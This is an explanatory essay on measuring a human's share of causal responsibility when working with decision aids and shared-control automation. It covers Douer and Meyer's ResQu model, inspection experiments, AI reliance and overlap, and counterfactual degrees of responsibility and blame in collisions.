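Douer and Meyer also suggest that the share can measure "meaningful human control", the idea that people should have enough information and authority to make real decisions about what machines do, especially weapons. They reason that control cannot be meaningful unless the person has some causal responsibility. Even if so, a high share does not establish meaningful control, because someone who decides by flipping a coin can have a high share. A low share does not rule it out either, because a reviewer who always agrees with the machine may have been ready and able to refuse. The share is more useful as a warning. If it is close to zero, someone should find out whether the reviewers are checking anything.

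### Predicting the share

A bank that already uses the system can calculate the human's share from its records, but one still deciding whether to buy it must predict how the reviewers will behave. Douer and Meyer predict this behavior with signal detection theory, which describes how people and machines tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence is ambiguous.

The theory uses two quantities, detection sensitivity and the response criterion. Detection sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average evidence for each kind of case, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the two kinds look identical, and at 3 they are easy to tell apart. The response criterion is the threshold for calling a case positive. A factory that loses more by shipping a bad product than by scrapping a good one should set this threshold low, so that even weak signs of a defect lead to rejection.

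The calculation starts with the machine's sensitivity and criterion, which determine how often it raises correct and false alarms. Combined with how common real targets are, these rates give the probability of a target after an alarm and after no alarm. A rational person then uses two thresholds, accepting weaker evidence after an alarm and requiring stronger evidence without one. The person's sensitivity determines how often the evidence passes each threshold. Together, these results give the probability of each of the four combinations of machine answer and human choice, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in the bank.

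These predictions depend on several assumptions. Douer and Meyer assume that:

- the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve with the same spread
- the person and the machine's designers attach the same costs to each kind of error, whatever the machine recommends
- the person and the machine observe uncorrelated properties
- the person is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is.

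Douer and Meyer accept that this is a best case and suggest varying the assumptions to see how much the result depends on them. They varied the costs and found that a person whose priorities differ greatly from the designers' should rely less on the machine, even a very accurate one. Calculating the share from actual decisions requires none of these assumptions, so the measured figure is more trustworthy when it is available.

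### Stable conditions, probabilities and time

Even the measured share requires the person and the machine to behave consistently. The system must be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change, and ergodic, meaning that a long series of observations is representative of how it behaves. Learning or fatigue can violate these conditions.

Suppose a reviewer copies the system all morning and flips coins all afternoon. The human's share is 0% in the morning and 100% in the afternoon, an average of 50%. But the whole day's decisions combined show 75% agreement, which gives a share of 81%. Combining the decisions of several reviewers with different habits can inflate the share in the same way.

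Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the human's share only for periods when behaviour is stable. In their experiments, they gave each participant 100 trials with each system and treated the first 50 as practice. When behaviour keeps changing, they suggest repeating the calculation at intervals to see whether the result stabilises. This advice is reasonable for a laboratory but harder to follow in a workplace where the software changes every few weeks.

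The probabilities can also be difficult to estimate. A reviewer who overrules 1% of recommendations has a true share of 8%, but there is about a 60% chance that a sample of 50 decisions will contain no overruling, which would give an estimated share of zero. Douer and Meyer reply that exact values are often unnecessary, because a rough idea of how the person's ability compares with the machine's can narrow the share to a range. That would be enough to tell a share of 10% from one of 60%, though perhaps not to settle a legal dispute.

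The model also leaves out time, so it cannot show the disadvantage of an operator who has two seconds to object. Douer and Meyer proposed adding the rate at which a person can take in information, but five years after they first submitted the model for publication, they still listed this as future work.

### A zero share in a dairy

Douer and Meyer introduce the model by discussing shared and supervisory control, and say it can be applied to both. But their worked examples are decision aids, such as alarms and classifiers, which the 2018 definition of shared control excludes.

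*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) comes closest to studying supervision. It examines a cheese factory operator who watches over 30 milk containers from a control room. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and gives a false alert. If the operator flushes a container that still has milk in it, the factory loses 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but if the container is empty, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

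With 30 containers emptying almost five times a day, only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty was right 90% of the time. Even when an operator remembers a container as full, there is a 99.8% chance that the alert is correct. Flushing at once would then cost an expected 11 shekels or so, compared with about 748 for checking first. Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always obey the alert, and that the human share is therefore zero. They repeat the misprinted formula, but both versions give zero here.

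The share of zero is for an ideal operator. Douer and colleagues did not observe how often the real operators went to check, and any who sometimes did would have a share above zero. The result also assumes that memory is equally reliable in every case. By the same arithmetic, checking becomes worthwhile if the operator's recollection is about 600 times as likely when the container is full as when it is empty. Someone who had filled the container half an hour earlier might well be that sure, since the milk normally lasts four hours.

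More importantly for supervisory control, the calculation covers only one button and leaves out most of the operator's job, including connecting pipes, inspecting faults and calling maintenance staff. Douer and colleagues describe the study as a first application, limited to simple automation and one type of fault. It shows that the model can be applied to an alarm in a supervisor's control room.

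### Steering and supervising

No one seems to have published the human share for continuous shared control, such as a driver and a motor turning the same wheel. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing measures, including Douer and Meyer's, suit abstract situations in which a party can choose not to act. In traffic, even a stationary car affects everyone around it. The paper proposes counting how many safe moves one vehicle leaves another. If a car would leave its neighbour six safe moves by staying put but moves closer and leaves five, it scores one sixth. This is a sensible way to compare separate vehicles, but it doesn't divide responsibility between a driver and the automation in the same car.

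A more recent study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), did examine drivers and automation sharing a steering wheel. In it, 24 people drove a simulator in which the automation followed a set path and sometimes headed for a motorcyclist. As a rough measure of the driver's contribution, the researchers measured how far the car strayed from the automation's path. They found no evidence that this distance differed between haptic shared control and traded control. Like the human share, this measure misses agreement, since a driver who actively steers along the same path as the automation scores zero. George and colleagues call for objective ways to assign responsibility in traffic.

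Applying the ResQu formula directly to steering would produce strange results. Take the wheelchair that gives the user's command a weight of 0.4 and the machine's a weight of 0.6, and suppose the user and the machine each independently command full left half the time and full right the other half. The chair can then make four different turns, two for each machine command, and the user's share in the exact turn is 50%. But the machine always determines whether the chair goes left or right, so the user's share in the direction is zero. If the user's weight falls to 0.1, their share in the exact turn stays at 50%, although their command now changes the turn only a quarter as much. The share stays the same because entropy depends on how many different results are possible and how likely each is, not on how far apart they are.

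Haptic steering also makes it hard to separate the human's share from the machine's. The computer in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator kept adjusting its plan to the driver's earlier pushes, so counting everything the plan predicted as the machine's contribution would credit the machine with some of the driver's steering.

The same problem is worse for a supervisor, whose instructions become part of the machine's program. Someone who knew the program of ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, could predict the cut almost perfectly, so the surgeon's measured share would be close to zero even though their choice of implant had determined the shape of the cut. To avoid this, the analyst would have to separate the surgeon's instructions from the rest of the program before calculating the share.

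*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines the human contribution to a text as the proportion of the text's information that comes from the person's input. Suppose a passage carries 100 bits of information if the person's prompt is unknown, but only 40 once it is known. The prompt then accounts for 60 bits, and the human contribution is 60%. A similar calculation for ROBODOC would count whatever the choice of implant determined about the cut as the surgeon's contribution. It would also have to count a decision to abort the milling as a further human input, because the surgeon makes that decision only after the robot has started.

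## Does a more capable system shrink the human's share?

A more capable system usually shrinks the human's share. In Douer and Meyer's ResQu model, the human share falls as the machine gets better at telling cases apart, if the person uses the machine sensibly and weighs errors as its designers do. Experiments mostly support this, although people who are much worse at a task than the machine keep a larger share than they should.

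### Sensitivity and caution

A machine's detection sensitivity and its caution (the response criterion) affect the human's share differently. Douer and Meyer tested the model with simulated inspection systems that showed a red light for items they classified as defective and a green light for the rest. Three of these systems illustrate the difference.

| System | Sensitivity | Defective items that get a red light | Sound items that get a red light |
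|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Strong | 2.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Strong but jumpy | 2.3 | 99.6% | 65% |

The jumpy system turns red on much weaker evidence than the strong one, so it catches almost every defect but also raises a false alarm for most sound items. It is no better than the strong system at telling defective items from sound ones.

### Why the share falls

In the experiments, 40% of the items were defective. A red light from the weak system raised the chance of a defect from 40% to 60%, and a green light lowered it to 23%. With the strong system, the chances were 82% after a red light and 9% after a green one. A rational inspector needs more convincing evidence to overrule the strong system, and such evidence is rarer. Given the penalties for errors in the experiments, an inspector with a sensitivity of 1 should overrule the weak system on about 18% of items but the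 strong one on only about 1.5%. The resulting human share is 69% with the weak system and 12% with the strong one.

The human share is larger when the person is more sensitive. The lights mean the same as before, but an inspector who sees defects more clearly has good grounds for disagreeing with them more often. For an inspector with a sensitivity of 2.3, the share is 87% with the weak system and 47% with the strong one. Douer and Meyer state as a general proposition that the human share increases with the person's sensitivity and decreases with the machine's.

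They also calculated the share for many other combinations, using a weapon system in which one detected object in five is a real target.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the person's | Human share |
|---|---|
| More than three times as high | Close to 0% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Less than one third as high | Close to 100% |

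Under a further proposition, the human's share tends to 0 as the machine's sensitivity becomes infinitely greater than the human's, and to 1 as it becomes infinitely smaller.

The claim about a share of 1 holds when the machine becomes useless, because its answers then can't be used to predict the person's choices, but it fails when the machine stays the same and the person becomes perfect. Douer and Meyer's proof assumes that the choices of a person who ignores the machine are statistically independent of the machine's answers. That assumption is false when both are good judges, as with the bank reviewer who never sees the recommendation. An inspector who never made a mistake would have a share of only about 55% beside the strong system, because someone who knew the system's lights could still guess most of the inspector's decisions.

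Agreement of this kind also helps to explain why the human share is lower when the person and the system are both good judges than when both are poor ones. Douer and Meyer correctly point out that a good machine is worth consulting even for a good judge, while a poor machine adds little to anyone's judgement, but this accounts for only part of the difference. If the inspector and the system both have a sensitivity of 2.3, the share is 77% even when the inspector never looks at the light. Using the light as well as possible lowers it to 47%. So of the 53 points by which the share falls below 100%, 23 come from the inspector being right about the same items as the machine and only 30 from relying on it.

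### When designers and users have different priorities

A very sensitive machine can still leave much of the decision to the person if its designers set its threshold with different priorities from the operator's. The designers of a weapon system may worry most about missing an attack, for example, while its operator worries most about hitting civilians. Douer and Meyer found that when a machine was three times as sensitive as its operator and the two had similar response criteria, the operator's share was below 10%. When the criteria differed by a factor of more than ten, it rose to 40–50%. Different estimates of how common targets are would have the same effect. The machine's threshold made little difference when the operator was three times as sensitive as the machine, because such an operator hardly needs the machine's help.

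The jumpy inspection system gives a red light to 80% of items, and only 51% of those are defective. The inspector therefore learns little from a red light and has to judge the item almost unaided. A green light is 99% reliable, so the inspector should nearly always accept it, but only one item in five gets one. An inspector with a sensitivity of 1 should have a share of 73% with this system, compared with 12% with the strong one.

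The extra share comes with worse combined performance, since the best sensitivity this inspector can reach is 2.3 with the strong system but only 1.4 with the jumpy one. A designer could give people a larger share just by making the machine's advice less useful.

The effect also depends on the machine giving a yes-or-no answer. If inspectors could see the jumpy system's underlying score, as the workers at Siemens could with their classifier, they could apply their own threshold and recover most of the information that the lights leave out.

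### Approving and vetoing

Douer and Meyer's weapon operator has the same share of causal responsibility whether the operator must press a button to fire (in the loop) or to prevent firing (on the loop). The formula gives the same result because the weapon does what the operator chose in both versions.

The operator in this example also has unusual power, because they can fire at an object even if the machine has classified it as harmless. Many real approvers can only accept or refuse what the machine proposes, which can greatly reduce the human's share. When the inspector and the weak system both have a sensitivity of 1, the inspector's calculated share is 69%. It would fall to 36% if the inspector could overrule red lights but had to accept every item with a green one, even though the inspector would still make the final decision on every rejection.

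The equality between the two versions also requires the operator to answer every time. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, and the operator would refuse ten of them but misses the deadline on one in five. In the loop, 72 proposals go ahead. On the loop, 92 do, although the operator would refuse the same ten in both cases.

Time pressure can change the opinions too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an experiment in which some people saw an AI's advice before making their own decision. Under time pressure, they decided faster and followed bad advice more often than people who received the advice in other ways, though their overall accuracy was similar. The equality is therefore best read as applying to operators who have plenty of time and never miss a case.

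### What people did with a better machine

The predictions describe a perfectly rational person. In the first of Douer and Meyer's rectangle experiments, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging rectangles that were more likely to be defective the longer they were. The researchers varied how much the lengths of sound and defective items overlapped, giving half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student worked with both the weak and the strong system. They gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

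The table compares the share that Douer and Meyer predicted with the share they measured. The third column applies their formula to an inspector who never looks at the light. The last two columns give the best possible combined sensitivity of student and system, then the combined sensitivity the students achieved.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Share if the student ignored the light | Predicted share | Measured share | Best combined sensitivity | Achieved |
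|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 94% | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 94% | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 77% | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students relied more on the better system, and the less able students relied more on both systems. But the less able students still didn't rely on the better system enough. Their combined sensitivity with it was 2.0, against 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by copying the lights.

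In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated how much a person and a yes-or-no aid can achieve together. An aid with a sensitivity of 2 and a person with a sensitivity of 1 reach a combined sensitivity of 2.06 at best, hardly better than the aid alone. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 each reach about 1.3. People and machines therefore gain most from working together when they are about equally good, which is also when the human share is neither very high nor very low. When one is much better, the gain is tiny, and the person can lose it by trusting the aid slightly too much or too little.

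The second experiment gave 30 students a sensitivity of 1 and compared the strong system with the jumpy one. The predicted shares were 12% and 73%, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The results confirmed the surprising prediction that people should rely less on a very sensitive system when its threshold does not suit them. With the strong system, the students repeated the earlier mistake almost exactly. With the jumpy system, they treated red lights about as they should have but gave far too little weight to green ones. The combined sensitivity of the students and the jumpy system was 1.0, no better than the students' assigned sensitivity alone.

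Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between the average predicted and measured shares was 0.98. Douer and Meyer conclude that the model can predict what people do. The model ranks the combinations correctly, but it overstates the size of the differences between them, which a correlation does not test. For each ten-point rise in the predicted share, the measured share rose by only about six points.

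### Overruling the machine too often

Douer and Meyer attribute the excess to overconfidence among the less able students, who overestimated themselves compared with the strong system. Their main evidence is that the students changed their thresholds too little when the light changed. The gap between the thresholds for red and green lights should have been 3.9 standard deviations, but it was 2.0. Meyer and Kuchar describe a similar pattern in older studies of people who listened for faint sounds or inspected products. People often shift their thresholds too little when the odds or the consequences change, which researchers call "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the response criterion.

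In a later experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 students did the same task with a sensitivity of 1 while a partner sat behind each of them and watched. The students' measured share was 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one, again well above the predicted 69% and 12%.

These students' average rates of accepting and rejecting items after each light roughly describe 1,000 decisions with the strong system.

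| | Overruled the system | Corrected its errors | Added new errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the lights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| A rational inspector | 15 | 9 | 6 | 122 |
| The students | 149 | 44 | 105 | 187 |

The students overruled the strong system about ten times as often as they should have. They caught far more of its errors than a rational inspector would have, but they introduced more than two new errors for each one they corrected.

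Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. A sensitivity of 1 was the best anyone could achieve by measuring the rectangles exactly, but the students judged them by eye as they appeared in different places on the screen. Their decisions in the later experiment suggest that their real sensitivity was nearer 0.75. Errors in judging the rectangles make decisions harder to predict, which raises the human's measured share even when the person isn't overconfident. But people who judge less accurately should rely on the system more, so the students still trusted it too little.

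### How much people think they contributed

After working with each system, the students in Douer and Meyer's experiments rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The less able students in the first experiment gave themselves 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one. The more able students gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. In the second experiment, the averages were 2.3 with the strong system and 4.2 with the jumpy one. Across the six combinations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their own contribution quite accurately.

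The ratings show that people notice when they contribute less, but not that they know how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer converted the ratings and the shares to a common scale to compare them, and in the second experiment the results were identical. But that experiment compared only two systems, so the usual ways of converting the averages would produce identical results whenever the ratings and the shares put the systems in the same order.

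The students also seem to have based their ratings more on how good the system looked than on how often they had disagreed with it. In a statistical analysis of the ratings, opinions of the system had the largest indirect effect in both experiments, ahead of the measured share. A system that looks better than it is could therefore make people feel they contributed less than they did.

The three questions that made up the rating asked how far students had used the lights, how far they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without them. None mentioned responsibility. A separate question asked whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". For the strong system, the less able students gave this an average of 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale, although they had rated their own contribution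 at 2.5. They apparently saw no contradiction in a person contributing little and remaining responsible.

In the experiment with pairs, Douer and Meyer asked the students who made the decisions and the partners who watched them the same questions. The students rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one. Their partners rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference that could affect whom they would blame. The students were not impartial either, since they rated the weak system's ability below their own although the experiment had given both the same sensitivity.

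### When the person and the machine know the same things

The model assumes that the person and the machine have independent evidence. This was true in the experiments because the program chose the colour of each light according to whether the item was really defective, regardless of the rectangle's length, so an item that was hard for the student was no harder for the system. The assumption is unlikely to hold in a factory where both work from the same photograph.

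Shared evidence can greatly reduce the human share. If an inspector and a system both have a sensitivity of 2.3 but use identical evidence and the same threshold, they will agree about every item. The human share is then zero instead of 47%, even if the inspector never looks at the light. Douer and Meyer's figures are therefore probably too high for many real decision aids.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the evidence about a case as a pool of equally informative clues. The person and the AI each have some of these clues, and they may share some. The overlap coefficient is the proportion of the AI's clues that the person already has. A value of 0 means that all of the AI's clues are new to the person, and 1 means that none are.

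Suppose a doctor has 10 clues about a patient and an AI has 12, and 9 of them are the same. The AI has three clues the doctor lacks, and the doctor has one the AI lacks. If each gives only an overall estimate, a rational doctor should give the AI's estimate three times the weight of their own. If all the clues were different, the AI's estimate should get only 1.2 times the weight of the doctor's. Shared evidence therefore greatly reduces the influence a rational person should have when working with a slightly better-informed AI.

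Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap coefficient will stay about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same kinds of source. The person's contribution can still shrink. For example, an AI might be able to reach 60 clues in medical records and test results, while a doctor has 30 clues, including 20 of those 60. An early version of the AI that uses 15 clues would share about 5 with the doctor, leaving about 25 that only the doctor has. A later version that uses all 60 would share 20, leaving 10. The overlap coefficient is one third in both cases, but the doctor has much less to add to the later version.

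The doctor still has something to add, however, because the AI cannot reach those last 10 clues. Extra capability alone will not remove this part of the doctor's contribution, but new access could, for instance if the hospital installed microphones that let the AI hear the consultation. Amin and colleagues similarly note that new sensors could change the overlap itself. Predicting the human share therefore requires knowing what a new system can observe as well as how accurate it is.

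### Counting the same evidence twice

A rational person can never do worse by seeing an AI's answer, because they can ignore it. Amin and colleagues also consider a person who mistakenly treats the AI as an independent second opinion, which is known as correlation neglect. A doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray and then learns that the AI has flagged a possible tumour may take this as confirmation, even though the AI's answer is based on the same shadow.

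If the doctor already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, a doctor who makes this mistake still benefits from any AI, however weak. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, because the doctor gains little new information and becomes too sure of the old. When the overlap is 0.67 and the doctor's own clues are worth as much as knowing how common the disease is, the AI makes the doctor's decisions worse unless it has at least 68% as much information as the doctor. Above about 110%, the AI does better alone than the doctor does with its help. If the overlap is above 0.75, the doctor and AI together never beat the better of the two working alone.

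People who count shared evidence twice rely too little on an AI that knows more than they do and too much on one that knows less. The doctor with 10 clues should give the AI, which has 12, three times as much weight as themselves. If they neglect the overlap, they will use weights of 12 to 10 and keep too much influence. If the doctor had 12 clues and the AI 10, the same mistake would give the AI too much weight.

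Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people keep using it in the same imperfect way. The second condition matters because, in their model, AI never reaches that point if the person using it is rational. The paper is purely theoretical, and they list measuring overlap in real workplaces as future work.

### Sensible reliance and over-reliance

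The calculations show that the human share can fall a long way because the machine is better and relying on it leads to fewer mistakes. Making people disagree with the machine more often would then add errors. A falling share is therefore not always a sign that people have become lazy or gullible, though it is sometimes taken as one. The share can also fall because people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, in which case they need better information about the machine or more time to check it.

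Comparing the measured human share with the share a rational person would have can show whether the share fell because people relied on the system too much or because relying on it was reasonable. Over-reliance would make the measured share lower than the rational one. In the two experiments with 90 students, this happened in only one of six combinations, by two percentage points. In the other five, the students relied on the systems too little. The share fell in these experiments because it was reasonable to rely on a better system, and it would have fallen further if the students had acted more rationally.

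Many studies use a different test that can mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, the rational inspector with the strong system looks very over-reliant, because they accept 116 of its 125 errors. The students look better because they accepted only 81, although they made one and a half times as many errors overall. The inspector cannot know which lights are wrong, so following the right ones means accepting most of the wrong ones too. A rate of accepted errors shows over-reliance only if the person had enough evidence to recognise those errors.

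*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this problem by separating the performance people lose by following the machine too often or too seldom overall from the performance they lose by following it on the wrong occasions. By this method, about two thirds of the students' extra errors in the pairs experiment came from overruling the system too often, and one third came from overruling it on the wrong items. Training the students to spot defects would help with the second kind of error, while telling them that the system was right 87% of the time might help with the first, which was more common.

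A single decision is harder to judge. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) recommends recording what people think before they see the advice. People who then switch from a wrong answer to correct advice have relied on it properly, and those who switch from a right answer to incorrect advice have relied on it too much. If their first opinion already matched the advice, the record does not show whether they relied on it. Douer and Meyer's students saw the light and the rectangle together, so their records cannot show whether a student deferred to the advice or simply agreed with it in any particular case.

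The students also worked in conditions that discourage over-reliance. They had one task and short sessions, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. An operator who watches a reliable system for months, while doing other work and rarely hearing about its mistakes, has fewer chances to notice when it is wrong. The students relied too little on their system, but this is weak evidence about such operators, who may well rely on theirs too much.

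## Who caused a single past event?

An average share describes many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a single event. Suppose the bank reviewer who overrules one recommendation in ten approves a loan, and the borrower defaults. The reviewer's share is 47% whether they followed the system on this loan or overruled it, though an investigator would treat those two cases very differently. The investigator also cannot calculate a share for this loan alone, because the formula uses the probability of each result, and a single application with one recommendation and one decision gives no probabilities.

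Investigators usually explain a single event by comparing what happened with what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Philosophers call this a counterfactual comparison. Methods differ in which alternatives they allow and how much the investigator has to know.

### The but-for test and degrees of responsibility

Under the but-for test, a basic legal test of causation, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when there were more causes than the outcome needed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Changing any one vote would not have changed the winner, so by the but-for test no voter caused the victory. In another of their examples, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's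 would have broken it a moment later, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that avoids both mistakes. An act can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some altered version of events. If five of the eleven voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive, so all eleven votes were causes. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

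Billy's throw would pass the same test if Suzy had not thrown, so the definition needs another condition. In the altered version, the act must still lead to the outcome when the investigator resets any intermediate events to what actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the investigator restores that fact, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause.

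Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause gets 0. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. In a 6–5 election, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1. Those degrees add up to 6 rather than 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

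The degree of responsibility also depends on how the investigator describes the events. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy get 1/2 each. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy gets 0. Suzy then gets 1 if the investigator may imagine Billy throwing and missing, even though he never misses, and 1/2 otherwise.

In a factory, each one's degree of responsibility depends on how the designer combined the decisions. Suppose a classifier and an inspector judge each circuit board separately, and both approve a faulty one. If a board ships only when both approve it, each has a degree of 1, because either could have stopped it alone. If one approval is enough, each has a degree of 1/2, because the other would also have had to reject the board. If one approval is enough but the inspector sees the classifier's score and approves the board only because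 the score is high, the inspector's degree stays at 1/2. The classifier's rises to 1, because a low score would have led the inspector to reject the board too.

Some evidence suggests that the measure describes how people think about responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did.

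Douer and Meyer decided against using the measure for system design because it applies to one known set of actions and one outcome, while a designer needs an average over many possible futures. This limitation doesn't matter to someone investigating one accident. They also object that people and machines mostly perform joint tasks in which each depends on the other. That objection applies to accidents too, because changes are easy to count when eleven people vote separately but much harder to count when one party's action depends on the other's.

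### A collision under shared control

Suppose a car's computer combines the driver's steering with the machine's, giving the driver a weight of 0.3 and the machine a weight of 0.7. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left and the machine steers 0, so the car turns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 degrees to the left. The car needed to turn 4 degrees to clear an obstacle, so it hits the obstacle.

If the driver had steered 14 degrees, the car would have turned 4.2 degrees and cleared the obstacle. If the machine had steered 2 degrees, the car would have turned 4.4 degrees and also cleared it. Both were decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the driver's weight of 0.3 does not make the driver only 30% responsible. The engineer who chose the weight was decisive too, because with a weight of 0.4 the driver's 10 degrees of steering would have turned the car the 4 degrees it needed.

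The driver would have had to steer at least 3.3 degrees further, and the machine only 1.4 degrees. This difference does not affect their degrees of causal responsibility, because the measure counts how many acts would have to change, not how large each change is.

Suppose the driver could not have steered more than 12 degrees at that speed. With the machine at 0, the car would have turned at most 3.6 degrees, so the driver could not have prevented the collision alone. But if the machine had steered 1 degree, the driver's choice between 10 and 12 would have decided whether the car hit the obstacle. The driver needs one other change to be decisive and so has a degree of 1/2, while the machine's degree is still 1.

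The calculation treats the driver and the machine alike, even if only one of them did anything unusual. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal. If the machine's job was to avoid obstacles, steering 2 degrees would have been normal, so its failure to do so is a good explanation of the collision. If its only job was to keep the car in its lane, the driver's steering is a better explanation.

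The driver may also not have known that the computer would reduce 10 degrees to 3. Chockler and Halpern account for such ignorance by separating blame from responsibility. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten members, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

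By this measure, a driver who was sure that 10 degrees would be enough has a degree of blame of 0. A lawyer might reply that the driver should have read the manual, which explained the weighting. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar argument about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what they knew, but high given what they should have known. The measure does not determine which of these figures a court should use.

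### Taking turns and failing to intervene

The answer changes if the car uses traded control. Suppose the autopilot had control and steered 3 degrees. The driver could have turned the wheel 14 degrees without any effect, unless doing so also switched the autopilot off. Only the autopilot's steering was decisive. If the driver had been in control instead, the reverse would be true.

The investigator therefore needs to know who had control while the car could still avoid the obstacle. This may not be the party in control at impact. Suppose steering could have prevented the collision until two seconds before impact. If the driver handed over control one second before impact, the autopilot could not have prevented the collision, and the driver's earlier steering caused it. If the driver handed over three seconds before impact and would otherwise have steered around the obstacle, both the handover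 and the autopilot's steering were decisive.

A supervisor who only watches can cause the collision by failing to intervene. The but-for test applies to omissions as well as acts, so the failure was a cause if intervening would have prevented the collision. If the supervisor needed three seconds to take over but had only two, the car would have hit the obstacle anyway, so their failure to intervene was not a cause, even though watching the road was their job. Douer and Meyer describe a similar problem, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out.

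A supervisor may also have had enough time but no sign of trouble. Their failure to intervene was then a cause of the collision, with a degree of responsibility of 1. But if they reasonably put the chance of a collision at one in a thousand, their degree of blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is only 0.001. If they were looking at their phone while a screen in front of them showed the obstacle, their degree of blame is close to 1 when based on what they should have known.

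The main difficulty with omissions is that too many of them pass the but-for test. A passenger's failure to grab the wheel also passes, as does a colleague's failure to telephone the supervisor. We mention the supervisor's failure and leave out the passenger's because the supervisor had a duty to watch. The duty did not make the failure a cause, but it explains why an investigator would single it out.

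The design of a safeguard also affects each person's degree of responsibility. If either of two supervisors could have stopped a machine alone and neither did, each has a degree of 1. If stopping it required both of them, each has a degree of 1/2.

### Two measures for a single decision

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading. An inquiry found that the bank had ignored an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer use the case to ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turned out to be right. Many warning systems produce mostly false alarms, so ignoring a warning can be sensible.

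Their 2023 paper gives two measures for a single decision. The information measure is the person's part in forming the information behind the decision. The investigator calculates how likely each possible state of affairs was in three ways: from the machine's information alone, from the person's own information alone, and from both together. The person's part is

D(both, machine alone) / [D(both, machine alone) + D(both, person alone)]

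D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. The person's part is 0 if their own information made no difference, as when an inspector sees a score but no photograph, and 1 if the machine's information made no difference.

The reasonableness measure compares the option the person chose with the best one available, given everything they knew:

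reasonableness = e^(expected payoff of the chosen option − expected payoff of the best option)

The best option always scores 1, and an option that is much worse scores almost 0.

In the paper's worked example, a person should accept signals, which make up one case in five, and reject the rest, which are noise. A correct decision earns 10, accepting noise loses 10, and missing a signal loses 20. The system identifies 69% of signals and wrongly classifies 7% of noise as signals. It classifies one case as a signal, but the person sees strong evidence of noise and rejects the case.

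| Information used | Chance that the case is a signal |
|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 72% |
| The person's evidence alone | 1% |
| Both | 8% |

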